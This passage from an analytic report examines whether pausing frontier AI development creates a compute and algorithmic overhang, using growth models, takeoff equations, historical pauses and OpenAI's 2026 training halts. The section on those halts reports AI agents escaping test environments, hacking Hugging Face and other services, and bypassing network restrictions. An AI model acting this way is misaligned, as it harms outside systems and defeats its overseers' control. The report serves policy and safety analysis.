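where t is the time in years, and g and a are the earlier growth rates of experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency, as natural logarithms. If experimental compute had been growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, then freezing E would leave methods 1.9 to 2.2 times as efficient after one year and 3.3 to 5.3 times after three. (The lower figures set λ at 1 and the higher ones at 0.5.) Without the freeze they would be 27 times as efficient after three years.

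In the model, compute is the only input to research. If human researchers are added as an input, slower hiring also reduces progress, which gives a pause a second way to shrink the overhang. Another commenter on the essay doubted that fewer people would enter the field unless the pause had already lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue. That seems right for a training cap, since companies would still need researchers. A full research pause would move many of them to safety or customer products within months, though most could move back. After the pause, AI agents could also replace some of the missing staff. According to Epoch AI, the use of agents by OpenAI's researchers, measured in dollars, has recently doubled about every month.

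### Low, middle and high cases

The cases below use assumptions made for this report, not published forecasts. In each case, the overhang is the growth in the stock of chips multiplied by the gain from methods that developers have found but can't yet use. Each case also assumes that a company's largest training run uses the same share of its chips as before the slowdown. Developers could make that run much bigger by taking chips from other work, but they could also do that without a slowdown, so the overhang excludes this gain.

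A chip limit alone creates almost no overhang, because developers use all their chips and adopt new methods as they find them. The third rule in the tables therefore combines a chip limit with a training cap.

| Rule | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Chip spending stays flat; no methods go unused | New capacity grows 2.5-fold a year; half of a threefold yearly gain goes unused | Developers' compute quadruples yearly; half of a tenfold yearly gain goes unused |
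| Full research pause | Chip spending halves; nobody finds new methods | Chip spending stays flat; researchers outside the rule make a quarter of a threefold yearly gain | New capacity grows 2.5-fold a year; researchers outside the rule make half of a threefold yearly gain |
| Training cap and chip limit | Factories only replace old chips; no methods go unused | Factories only replace old chips; methods improve twofold in one year or fourfold in three, and half of the gain goes unused | Evasion keeps chip spending at half its old level; half of a threefold yearly gain goes unused |

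"Half" and "a quarter" are fractions of the gain in orders of magnitude, so half of a threefold gain is a factor of about 1.7. Multiplying the factors for chips and methods gives the following overhangs.

| Rule | One year: low, middle, high | Three years: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 2, 5, 13 | 6, 90, 2,000 |
| Full research pause | 1.5, 2.6, 4.6 | 3, 13, 90 |
| Training cap and chip limit | 1, 1.4, 2.6 | 1, 2, 17 |

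The commenter's 32,000 is well above the highest of these. To reach it in three years, developers' compute would have to quadruple every year while methods improved eightfold a year, and none of the improvement could be usable before the end. The closest real rule to this would stop all frontier training but leave research alone. At the middle growth rates, progress under that rule would accumulate by a factor of about 17 from chips and 27 from methods, or roughly 470 combined.

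If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a 90-fold overhang equals about 20 months of ordinary progress, 16 months less than the 36-month cap. Developers would have used about seven of those 16 months' worth of progress during the cap, through better methods. The other nine are missing because the world's stock of chips grows more slowly than the largest training runs have. A developer could recover some of those nine months by giving its next run a larger share of its chips.

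On the same scale, about 11 months of progress build up during a three-year research pause in the middle case, and about three months under a cap combined with a chip limit. About seven months build up under a one-year cap. The uncertainty is much greater for longer slowdowns because errors in the yearly growth rate compound. For a three-year training cap, the high case is more than 300 times the low one, mostly because of different assumptions about algorithms and investment.

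## How quickly stored inputs become capability

In the middle case above, developers come out of a three-year training cap with about 20 months of ordinary progress unused. The faster they can use it, the more sudden the jump in capability. To turn stored chips and methods into capability, a developer must combine them, train a model and fix what went wrong, and some of that work takes time no matter how many chips are available.

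### Catching up or resuming

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes* essay for AI Impacts describes two extreme models of what happens after a pause. In the catch-up model, developers return at once to the curve they would have followed without the pause. In the resume model, they continue at the old rate from where they stopped. A leading company that pauses alone gets its lead back in the catch-up model, but in the resume model it loses a month of lead for every month it waits.

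In this example, every developer pauses for 24 months. The table measures capability in months of ordinary progress since the pause began. In the halfway case, developers progress at twice the ordinary rate for a year after the pause, then at the ordinary rate.

| | Level just after month 24 | Level at month 36 | Level at month 48 | Months spent between levels 12 and 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 24 | 36 | 48 | 12 |
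| Full catch-up | 24 | 36 | 48 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0 | 24 | 36 | 6 |
| Resume | 0 | 12 | 24 | 12 |

If models become dangerous between levels 12 and 24, full catch-up gives researchers no time to study them as they pass through those levels. The halfway case gives researchers six months. In the resume model, progress stays a year behind schedule permanently, so the pause only delays progress and the overhang objection fails.

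"Halfway" could also mean that developers recover all the lost progress, but slowly. If they kept working at double speed for two years, they would be back on the old curve by month 48. They would still spend six months between levels 12 and 24. How long the delay lasts depends on how much progress developers recover, and their speed determines how much working time researchers lose.

### How good a much larger run would be

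To find out which model is closer to the truth, Stein-Perlman suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 an AI system trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. One can also ask how much worse the result of a training run of 10^28 operations would be now than in a few years. If the earlier system would be nearly as good, compute matters most, and developers with enough chips can catch up quickly. If it would be much worse, developers learn something in the intervening years that a pause might also prevent them from learning.

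*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides a partial answer to the 2018 question. Researchers had already invented the transformer by then. The later improvements that the paper counts, up to 2023, multiply to a factor of about ten, with 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data and 2.6 from everything else. On these figures, a developer using GPT-4's compute in 2018 would have done about as well as a developer using a tenth of it in 2023. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold loss equals about 17 months of growth. This is much less than the five years in question, which favours the catch-up model.

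But the factor of ten is probably too low. The estimate is for runs smaller than GPT-4's, and one of the two gains increases with size. It also leaves out better data and the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Nobody in 2018 had experience with training runs that large. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 operations to go better if the developer has done one of 10^27 a year earlier, but does not know how much better.

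### Steps that take time however many chips there are

Construction is the slowest step, but it matters mainly after a limit on chips, since a training cap leaves existing data centres running.

Testing at larger scale comes next, because a developer that has stayed under a cap for three years can't be sure that its new methods work in runs far above the cap. It would normally try them at several sizes in between, with each test depending on the results of the one before. Suppose a run and its evaluation take four months in total, and the developer has a 90-fold overhang to use up. It could do so in one step, two steps of about ninefold each, or four of about threefold, which would take four, eight or sixteen months. Using up 20 months of stored progress in that time means progressing at 5, 2.5 or 1.25 times the ordinary speed, before counting new discoveries. Competition would push developers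 to take fewer steps, though the cost of a failed giant run would give them a reason to take more.

More chips can finish a given training run sooner, but developers tend to use them for a bigger run, which also needs more data. Under the scaling rule that most developers have followed since 2022, model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a run with 17 times the compute needs about four times the data. Companies can collect some of that data during a slowdown.

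Developers can't collect data on how people use a model that doesn't exist yet. Stein-Perlman lists several ways in which AI progress leads to more progress: better models bring in revenue, investors, skilled staff and data on user behavior, and they help with research. A slowdown weakens all of these, which makes developers less likely to catch up fully afterward. A ban on releasing new models would affect later progress less than a ban on training them, because companies learn to build stronger models mainly by training.

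The amount of this work left when a rule ends depends on what the rule allowed. Under a cap, developers can gather data, write the software and run all the smaller tests in advance, so only the larger tests and the final run remain. After a full research pause, nearly everything remains. Developers can therefore use up the overhang from a cap sooner than that from a research pause. Eight to sixteen months seems a fair guess for the 90-fold case, though it rests only on the invented steps. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* says the lost time would be serious only if developers caught up within a year at most, a limit that falls within this range.

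### How far AI agents shorten the work

Those step lengths assume that people do most of the research, which is becoming less true. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a small team at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier rate.

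Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is very uncertain, since other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

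By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own research. AI is automating some of the work, but people remain involved. By late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps to build its successors.

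The two assessments don't strictly contradict each other, since they cover different companies and measure different things. A doubling on well-defined tasks may also overstate the speed-up in research as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR tested less well-defined work in a later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

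After a slowdown, much of the work would be tasks that AI does well, such as adapting code to larger clusters, tuning settings and finding out why a run failed. Suppose catching up takes twelve months, half of it labour and half of it waiting for runs to finish. If AI doubles the speed of the labour, catching up takes nine months. If AI makes the labour ten times as fast, catching up still takes about six and a half months. According to a summary of *From AGI to ASI*, even fully automated researchers have to run experiments and wait for physical results.

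In *Speed-up calculator*, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimates how much faster progress would be if AI did all the research. In his model, each improvement in AI helps it find the next one sooner. Let r be the strength of this loop. If r is below one, the loop multiplies the speed of progress by 1/(1 − r), so r = 0.5 doubles it. If r is above one, progress keeps accelerating even on fixed hardware. With r below one, Davidson's best guesses make software progress 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and growing compute for the rest, total progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. A sixteen-month catch-up would then take under eight months.

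### How research speed responds to compute

Chips stored up during a slowdown can go into one large training run, but they can also go into research. Economists describe the second effect with an elasticity, ε. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, capability F rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · C^ε

where C is the compute used for capability research and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. If ε were 1, ten times the compute would make research ten times as fast. At ε = 0.7, it makes research 5 times as fast, and at ε = 0.5 only 3.2 times. One reason to expect a value below 1 is duplication. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise assumes that parallel research efforts partly repeat each other.

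Gan assumes ε = 0.5 rather than estimating it. In the 18-month takeoff scenario described earlier, research becomes ten times as productive during the takeoff, so the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

If a slowdown before takeoff leaves the developer with M times as much compute at the start, Gan's equations give a takeoff of T months, where

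e^(γT) = 1 + M^(−ε) · (e^(18γ) − 1)

and γ is ε times the monthly growth rate of compute. The table shows the results for a fourfold increase in compute, which is one year's growth in the model, and for a 17-fold increase, which is what the world's stock of chips would reach in three years if sales kept to their trend. Each row keeps the takeoff without a slowdown at 18 months.

| ε | Starting speed, 4 times the compute | Takeoff | Starting speed, 17 times the compute | Takeoff |
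|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 13 months | 2.3 times | 9.1 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 11.2 months | 4.1 times | 6.4 months |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 10 months | 7.3 times | 4.6 months |

Extra compute speeds up the whole takeoff less than it speeds up research at the start. With ε = 0.5 and 17 times the compute, research starts 4.1 times as fast, but the whole takeoff is only 2.8 times as fast. Without a slowdown, the developer's compute would have grown eightfold during the 18 months, so the extra starting compute matters less over time.

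Most of the time lost comes from the early part of takeoff. In the same case, the first half of the rise in capability shrinks from 15 months to five, and the second half from about three months to 1.3. If safety research is most useful in the second half, this overhang removes less than two of the roughly three months that would otherwise be available for it.

These figures leave out stored methods, which would raise capability as soon as developers applied them. They also treat ε as constant, but it could well be lower for a sudden 17-fold increase than for a small one, because a research team needs time to think of enough good experiments to use all the new chips.

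### Whether compute limits software progress

ε depends partly on whether extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a lack of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and cover 27 company-years. Computation became far cheaper over that period relative to researchers' pay, and they estimated how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee.

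The result is an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can replace compute by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu's simplest version gives σ = 2.58. Their second version gives σ = −0.10. It assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, which need more compute as those models grow. A negative σ is impossible in their theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

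The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, given how little of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs in 2024. The first estimate is fragile too, falling to 1.49 when the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute.

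If the first version is right, many researchers running small experiments can keep finding useful methods under a cap or a chip limit, and more of those methods will be available when the restriction ends. If the second is right, small-scale research finds little, and developers have to make up for the missing large experiments afterwards, so their stored chips would help less than it seems. With 17 times the compute, a developer can run 17 times as many experiments at the size of its old models. But if it also makes its next model 17 times as large, it can run only as many experiments near that size as it previously could near the old one, so it has to choose between scaling up immediately and learning quickly.

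METR's findings are evidence against the most extreme version of the claim that compute is a bottleneck. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI has recently added a lot of research labour, and that the pace of progress has roughly doubled even though compute growth has not sped up. If compute already limited progress, the extra labour should have made little difference. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and always found that version more plausible. The argument depends on METR's estimate that AI caused most of the speed-up.

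### Methods that work better at larger scale

Small experiments can also mislead if a method's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports two sets of experiments. The first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, cut compute by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate results would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

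The second set, which produced the comparison with LSTMs, used models of up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It also showed that scale helped a modern transformer hardly more than it helped a transformer without most of the later improvements. A revised version of the paper extends the trends to the compute of 2023 and estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352. Together with the better balance of model size and data, it accounts for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. For a run of only 10^16 operations, progress over the whole period may have been 20-fold, less than hardware improved in a decade.

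The tested models were tiny, and a slightly different trend line would change the large numbers a lot. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that scale had a negligible effect on algorithmic gains. But they relied on statistics from past models, and newer models also tended to be larger, so the effects of date and size are hard to separate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a reason to think Gundlach and colleagues understate the effect of scale. They count mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, as a constant twofold gain, but other studies put the gain at sevenfold or twentyfold in larger runs. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success, but finds no conclusive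 evidence.

During a slowdown, small tests predict the large-scale benefit of some methods better than others. If a method cuts the required compute to a third at every scale, a small experiment is enough to show this, and developers can use the method in their first large run. Suppose another method only halves the compute in the same test, but its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. In a run a thousand times as large, it would cut the compute to a sixteenth. Developers might reject it during the slowdown because the first method looked better, or they might adopt it and end up with a much stronger model than they had planned for. Other methods become less useful at scale. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helps small runs but becomes counterproductive in very large ones.

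Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew historically, but only every 13 months for runs held at 10^18 operations. Over three years, efficiency would grow 35-fold at the first rate and 7-fold at the second. Even the slower rate comes mostly from a single discovery, the transformer. If this pattern continues, capability rises less under a cap, but developers then need some of the months in the step-by-step example to learn how well their new methods work at large scale.

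Forethought argues that algorithmic discoveries become harder to miss as researchers get more compute. This is a problem for plans that slow software progress while compute keeps growing, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by so much that any team that tried it would have noticed.

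## What earlier pauses show

Estimates of how fast AI developers would catch up after a pause rest mostly on models and small experiments. Technologies that stopped improving for some years and then started again provide another kind of evidence. If inputs that build up during a pause usually cause a jump in progress afterward, some of these technologies should have improved suddenly when progress resumed.

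### Heninger's search

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for such jumps and reported the results in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* He imagined governments banning all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifting the ban completely, and asked how likely catch-up growth would be.

Many technologies depend on one input the way AI depends on chips. Vehicles need engines, for example, and large structures need steel. Heninger defined "progress" and "input" loosely so as not to miss any cases, and was willing to count a society's general industrial capacity as an input. But the pause had to come from outside the technology, such as from a war or a law, because a technology that stalls when engineers are stuck is weak evidence of what happens after a ban.

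Heninger searched several hundred graphs from two collections for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a product's average cost and the quantity produced. AI Impacts' own investigation of discontinuous progress has 21 case studies, mostly of record performance. For each match, Heninger checked what had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. Heninger also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later made fully legal again.

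The search found no good example. Many of the graphs had no clear trend to return to. In many others, growth after a pause was as fast as before or slower. Sudden jumps happened occasionally, but more often after accelerating growth than after a pause.

### The land speed record

The closest case is the land speed record. After 1939, drivers set no new record until 1947 and made little further progress until 1963, when the record began to climb extremely fast.

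The cause looks like an overhang. Industry moved to more urgent work during the Second World War, but engines kept improving, and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The military got them first, and private buyers could not easily obtain one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car first took the land speed record in 1963.

The fast growth lasted only two years and did not quite reach the line Heninger had fitted to the records of 1920 to 1940. Then the record stalled again. This partial catch-up came 18 years after the war ended. For most of that time, the obstacle was that record-breakers could not buy a jet engine. They also never had much money, and even the most expensive record cars have cost no more than tens of millions of dollars.

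Heninger suggests that if the record had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car earlier and growth would have been smoother. That is plausible when no rule forbids using a better input early. Under a legal pause, strong interest would probably make growth less smooth, because developers would have to wait and would all hurry to use the better input once the pause ended.

### Stalls with technical causes

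The graph of optical cable capacity, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance, looks most like the predicted one, with a clear trend, a pause and then rapid growth back to the trend. But the pause came from within the industry. Cables improved in generations, and progress within each one levelled off after a while. Most new generations required one major design change, but the fourth required three that worked only in combination, so it took longer to arrive and brought a bigger gain.

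Particle accelerators followed a similar course. The record collision energy rose in three S-shaped curves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Progress slowed as physicists got less out of each design, then sped up again when they found a new one.

Heninger is right to exclude both cases, since nobody was holding these technologies back. The cases are closer to the older meaning of overhang, in which a discovery sets off the jump. A commenter on the essay argued that deep learning has often worked this way, with researchers quickly beating earlier results by trying algorithms that new hardware had made practical. If so, developers can sometimes turn extra compute into capability fast, which is premise 4 of the objection, but we still wouldn't know how much a pause would add.

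### Bans and regulations

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. American industry became much more efficient in those years, and producers abroad kept working, so one might expect production costs to have dropped suddenly when the ban ended. Heninger could not find comparable costs from before and after, because officials had changed how they reported economic data. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sharp fall in costs. But consumption is a weak proxy for cost, especially during the Great Depression, so this case is weak evidence for or against an overhang.

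American nuclear plants became steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety regulation reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power say looser rules could make construction about ten times cheaper, which would bring costs back to the level of the 1960s. Nobody predicts that costs would fall by a factor of about a million, to where the trend of 1963 to 1966 would have taken them by now.

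Heninger concedes that the trend would probably not have lasted so long anyway. A more serious weakness in the comparison is that the regulations are still in force, so nobody has seen what happens when they end. And if builders cut costs mainly by building plants and learning from them, then while they build few, they make little progress that they could use later. AI developers under a training cap, by contrast, would still be buying chips and testing methods.

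In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set conditions for others. Regulators have since relaxed some of these rules, but the field is still more restricted than before the halt. Heninger uses the case to support the wider claim that temporary bans tend to persist, but does not measure how fast the science moved afterwards.

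### Navies between the wars

Another commenter on Heninger's essay suggested a case missing from it, the limits on battleships that the main naval powers agreed to at Washington in 1922. The limits lasted until 1936 and largely stopped the building of new battleship fleets. But the United States got more performance out of the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left the treaty. The American response resembles what AI developers would do under a training cap, which would give them good reason to look for ways to achieve more with the same compute.

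The treaty also did not stop progress in one input, aircraft. Better engines, stronger airframes and new ways of attacking ships made aircraft carriers far more useful in those years. The United States entered the war with seven large carriers and one small escort carrier, then built 27 large ones and 114 escorts. The commenter counted an escort as 0.3 of a large carrier, which makes the wartime construction 8.4 times the earlier fleet.

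Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show some catch-up for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A blogger who writes about naval history then persuaded Heninger not to trust the figures. They mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and at some points seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten.

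The war explains most of the shipbuilding, so better figures would not resolve the question. The blogger pointed out that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, and that without the treaties and the war it would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945. The case therefore can't show how much of the growth came from releasing stored potential and how much from a huge increase in spending. The same problem could arise with AI if a pause ended because two countries had become more hostile, since both would probably increase spending at the same time.

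Heninger accepted that something a bit like an overhang may have happened in the American navy, but still concluded that overhangs are uncommon.

### How much the missing examples prove

An earlier pause can test the objection only if it had an outside cause, an input kept improving for other buyers during the pause, it later ended, and there is usable data on what followed. The table compares the cases on these points.

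| Case | Outside cause | Input kept improving | Restraint ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Yes, at first | Yes, jet engines | Yes | Two years of very fast growth, just short of the trend |
| Optical cables | No | Not relevant | Not relevant | Return to trend after three design changes |
| Particle accelerators | No | Not relevant | Not relevant | Fast growth with each new design |
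| Alcohol | Yes | Probably | Yes | Costs unknown, consumption lower |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Unclear | No | No test yet |
| Recombinant DNA | Partly, since scientists imposed it | Unclear | Partly | Not measured |
| US navy | Yes | Yes, aircraft | Yes | Very fast growth, mainly because of the war |

Only the land speed record comes close to meeting every condition, and it grew faster after the pause. The American navy meets all the conditions except the one on data, and it also grew faster. So Heninger's result mostly reflects how rarely these conditions occur together.

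The number of pauses that met the conditions matters more than the total number of graphs, because several hundred graphs of technologies that nobody ever restricted add almost no evidence about what happens after a pause. Suppose half of all technologies would jump after a pause that met the conditions. If Heninger had found ten such pauses, the chance of seeing no jumps would be only about one in a thousand. With two, it would be one in four.

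The land speed record also gives Heninger some support. Fast cars are a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so a pause in building them could not have slowed engine development. AI developers, by contrast, are major buyers of chips, so a long research pause would weaken demand for chips. Even though jet engines improved regardless of the pause, drivers caught up only partly and briefly.

Heninger also argues that overhangs are rare because new technologies depend on hype. They have to attract money before they make a profit, and even a temporary ban can destroy the hype. Investors may come back quickly, but skilled people who have moved to other fields come back more slowly. This argument partly fits AI companies. OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to investors' figures in Liu (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*,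 a report from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. A company with losses like that needs investors to stay hopeful, but it also has customers who would keep paying for its existing models during a pause.

Heninger expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if governments ever lift it, but still considers an overhang plausible enough to worry about. The search is a good reason not to assume developers would return all the way to the old trend. It is much weaker evidence that they would not speed up, because none of these technologies had rival companies with billions of dollars waiting to use the stored input.

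### OpenAI's two halts in 2026

AI itself has since provided a small test. OpenAI halted some of its frontier training in the summer of 2026 and again in September.

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could run code or reach the internet, then let jobs resume one by one as it secured them. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It said it would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

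OpenAI gave the fullest account on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and product work also continued. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons.

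The September halt was shorter but broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that OpenAI abandoned that run and planned to start a new one with more alignment training.

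OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). It restarted training on October 1. The halt lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which means it began on the day the agent escaped.

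The time was useful for safety. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

### Whether OpenAI caught up

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about two weeks after announcing the summer halt. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks. According to Liu, Altman said in August that new models would still come soon and that the halt would affect later releases. That suggests he did not expect OpenAI to make up all the lost time, but this was only a forecast because the largest run was still on hold.

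The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, 47 days after training resumed. According to OpenAI, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional work and by nine percentage points on a science test, and each test cost less than a third as much to run (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). Early testers complained that the model got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task, although OpenAI thinks some of them missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, 2026).

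This is clearly progress, but detecting catch-up growth would require knowing how much OpenAI's models would have improved over the same weeks without a halt. Release dates don't help much, because a company can release a model trained mostly before the halt or hold back a finished one.

The expected effect is also small. At the middle growth rates used earlier, effective compute at the frontier grows about 15-fold a year. If all progress had stopped, the two-week halt would have stored up a gain of about 11% and the 11-day halt about 8.5%. The true figures must be lower because a lot of work continued. To recover 11 lost days by November 17, OpenAI would have had to work about 23% faster than usual. Even METR, with far better access and a year of data, could not measure Anthropic's recent speed-up precisely.

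New safeguards may also have offset any hardware that accumulated during the halt. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. If that applied to every job, the same chips would do about 17% less work. OpenAI's total compute has been quadrupling every year, or growing about 5% every two weeks. Some of the restrictions remained after the halt ended, as at Asilomar.

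Safety may not have been the only reason for the summer halt. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions suspicions that the leading companies wanted to cut spending before selling shares to the public, or had run out of compute. Liu quotes some online commenters who wondered whether other laboratories would start to blame safety pauses for disappointing training runs. If OpenAI was short of chips, the halt left none idle and would fail Heninger's test of an outside cause.

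A halt at one company also doesn't stop the rest of the industry. Anthropic suspended some non-essential training around the same time, according to Beijing Business Today, but other developers kept releasing models and publishing methods that OpenAI could learn from. A company can recover from a short halt partly by copying its rivals, which it couldn't do if they had all stopped too.

A more informative test would need a halt of several months at more than one developer. The companies would have to publish how much compute they used for research before, during and after the halt, and outside evaluators would have to run the same tests on their best internal models throughout.

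## Whether a faster climb later carries more total danger

OpenAI's halts were too short to show how fast developers catch up after a pause. But even if developers catch up completely, the overhang objection depends on its fifth premise, that making the same progress quickly is more dangerous than making it steadily. Testing that premise requires adding up the danger over the whole period, including the years of the pause.

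### Moving hazard and removing it

Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards from different months add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − exp(−H)

In an example from Gan, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. H and the probability stay close while H is small. When H is large, extra hazard changes the probability less, because a catastrophe was already likely. Doubling H from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles the probability, from 9.5% to 18%, but doubling H from 2 to 4 raises the probability only from 86% to 98%.

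State hazard comes from models that already exist, and it adds up for as long as people live with them. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. The distinction goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. During a pause, people still face state hazard from existing models but no new step hazard.

A pause postpones the step hazard until development resumes. Suppose the next few models carry a total step hazard of 0.2, and developers wait three years before building them. If nothing else changes, people gain three years, but the models still have an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total hazard falls only if the pause makes the later steps safer, for example by giving researchers time to find better methods, or if developers give up those steps for good. People who worry about overhang expect the pause to make the later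 steps more dangerous, which would increase the total.

### How sharply danger rises with speed

To see what that worry requires, suppose that only steps are dangerous and that the hazard per year is v^p, where v is the speed of progress in units per year. A steady climb of four units in four years has a hazard of 1 in each year, so H = 4 whatever the exponent p is. (These units are arbitrary.)

If developers instead pause for three years and then cover all four units in one year, their speed in that year is 4 and H = 4^p. H is then 4 if p = 1, the same as for the steady climb, and 16 if p = 2. Going faster raises the hazard per year but shortens the time, so each unit of progress carries a hazard of v^(p − 1). A late rush is therefore more dangerous than a steady climb if p is above 1, equally dangerous if p is 1, and safer if p is below 1.

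Partial catch-up reduces the difference. The fourth path in the table is the earlier halfway case.

| Path to four units of progress | H at p = 1 | H at p = 1.5 | H at p = 2 | Cut in hazard needed to break even at p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb over four years | 4 | 4 | 4 | none |
| Three-year pause, then speed 4 for one year | 4 | 8 | 16 | fourfold |
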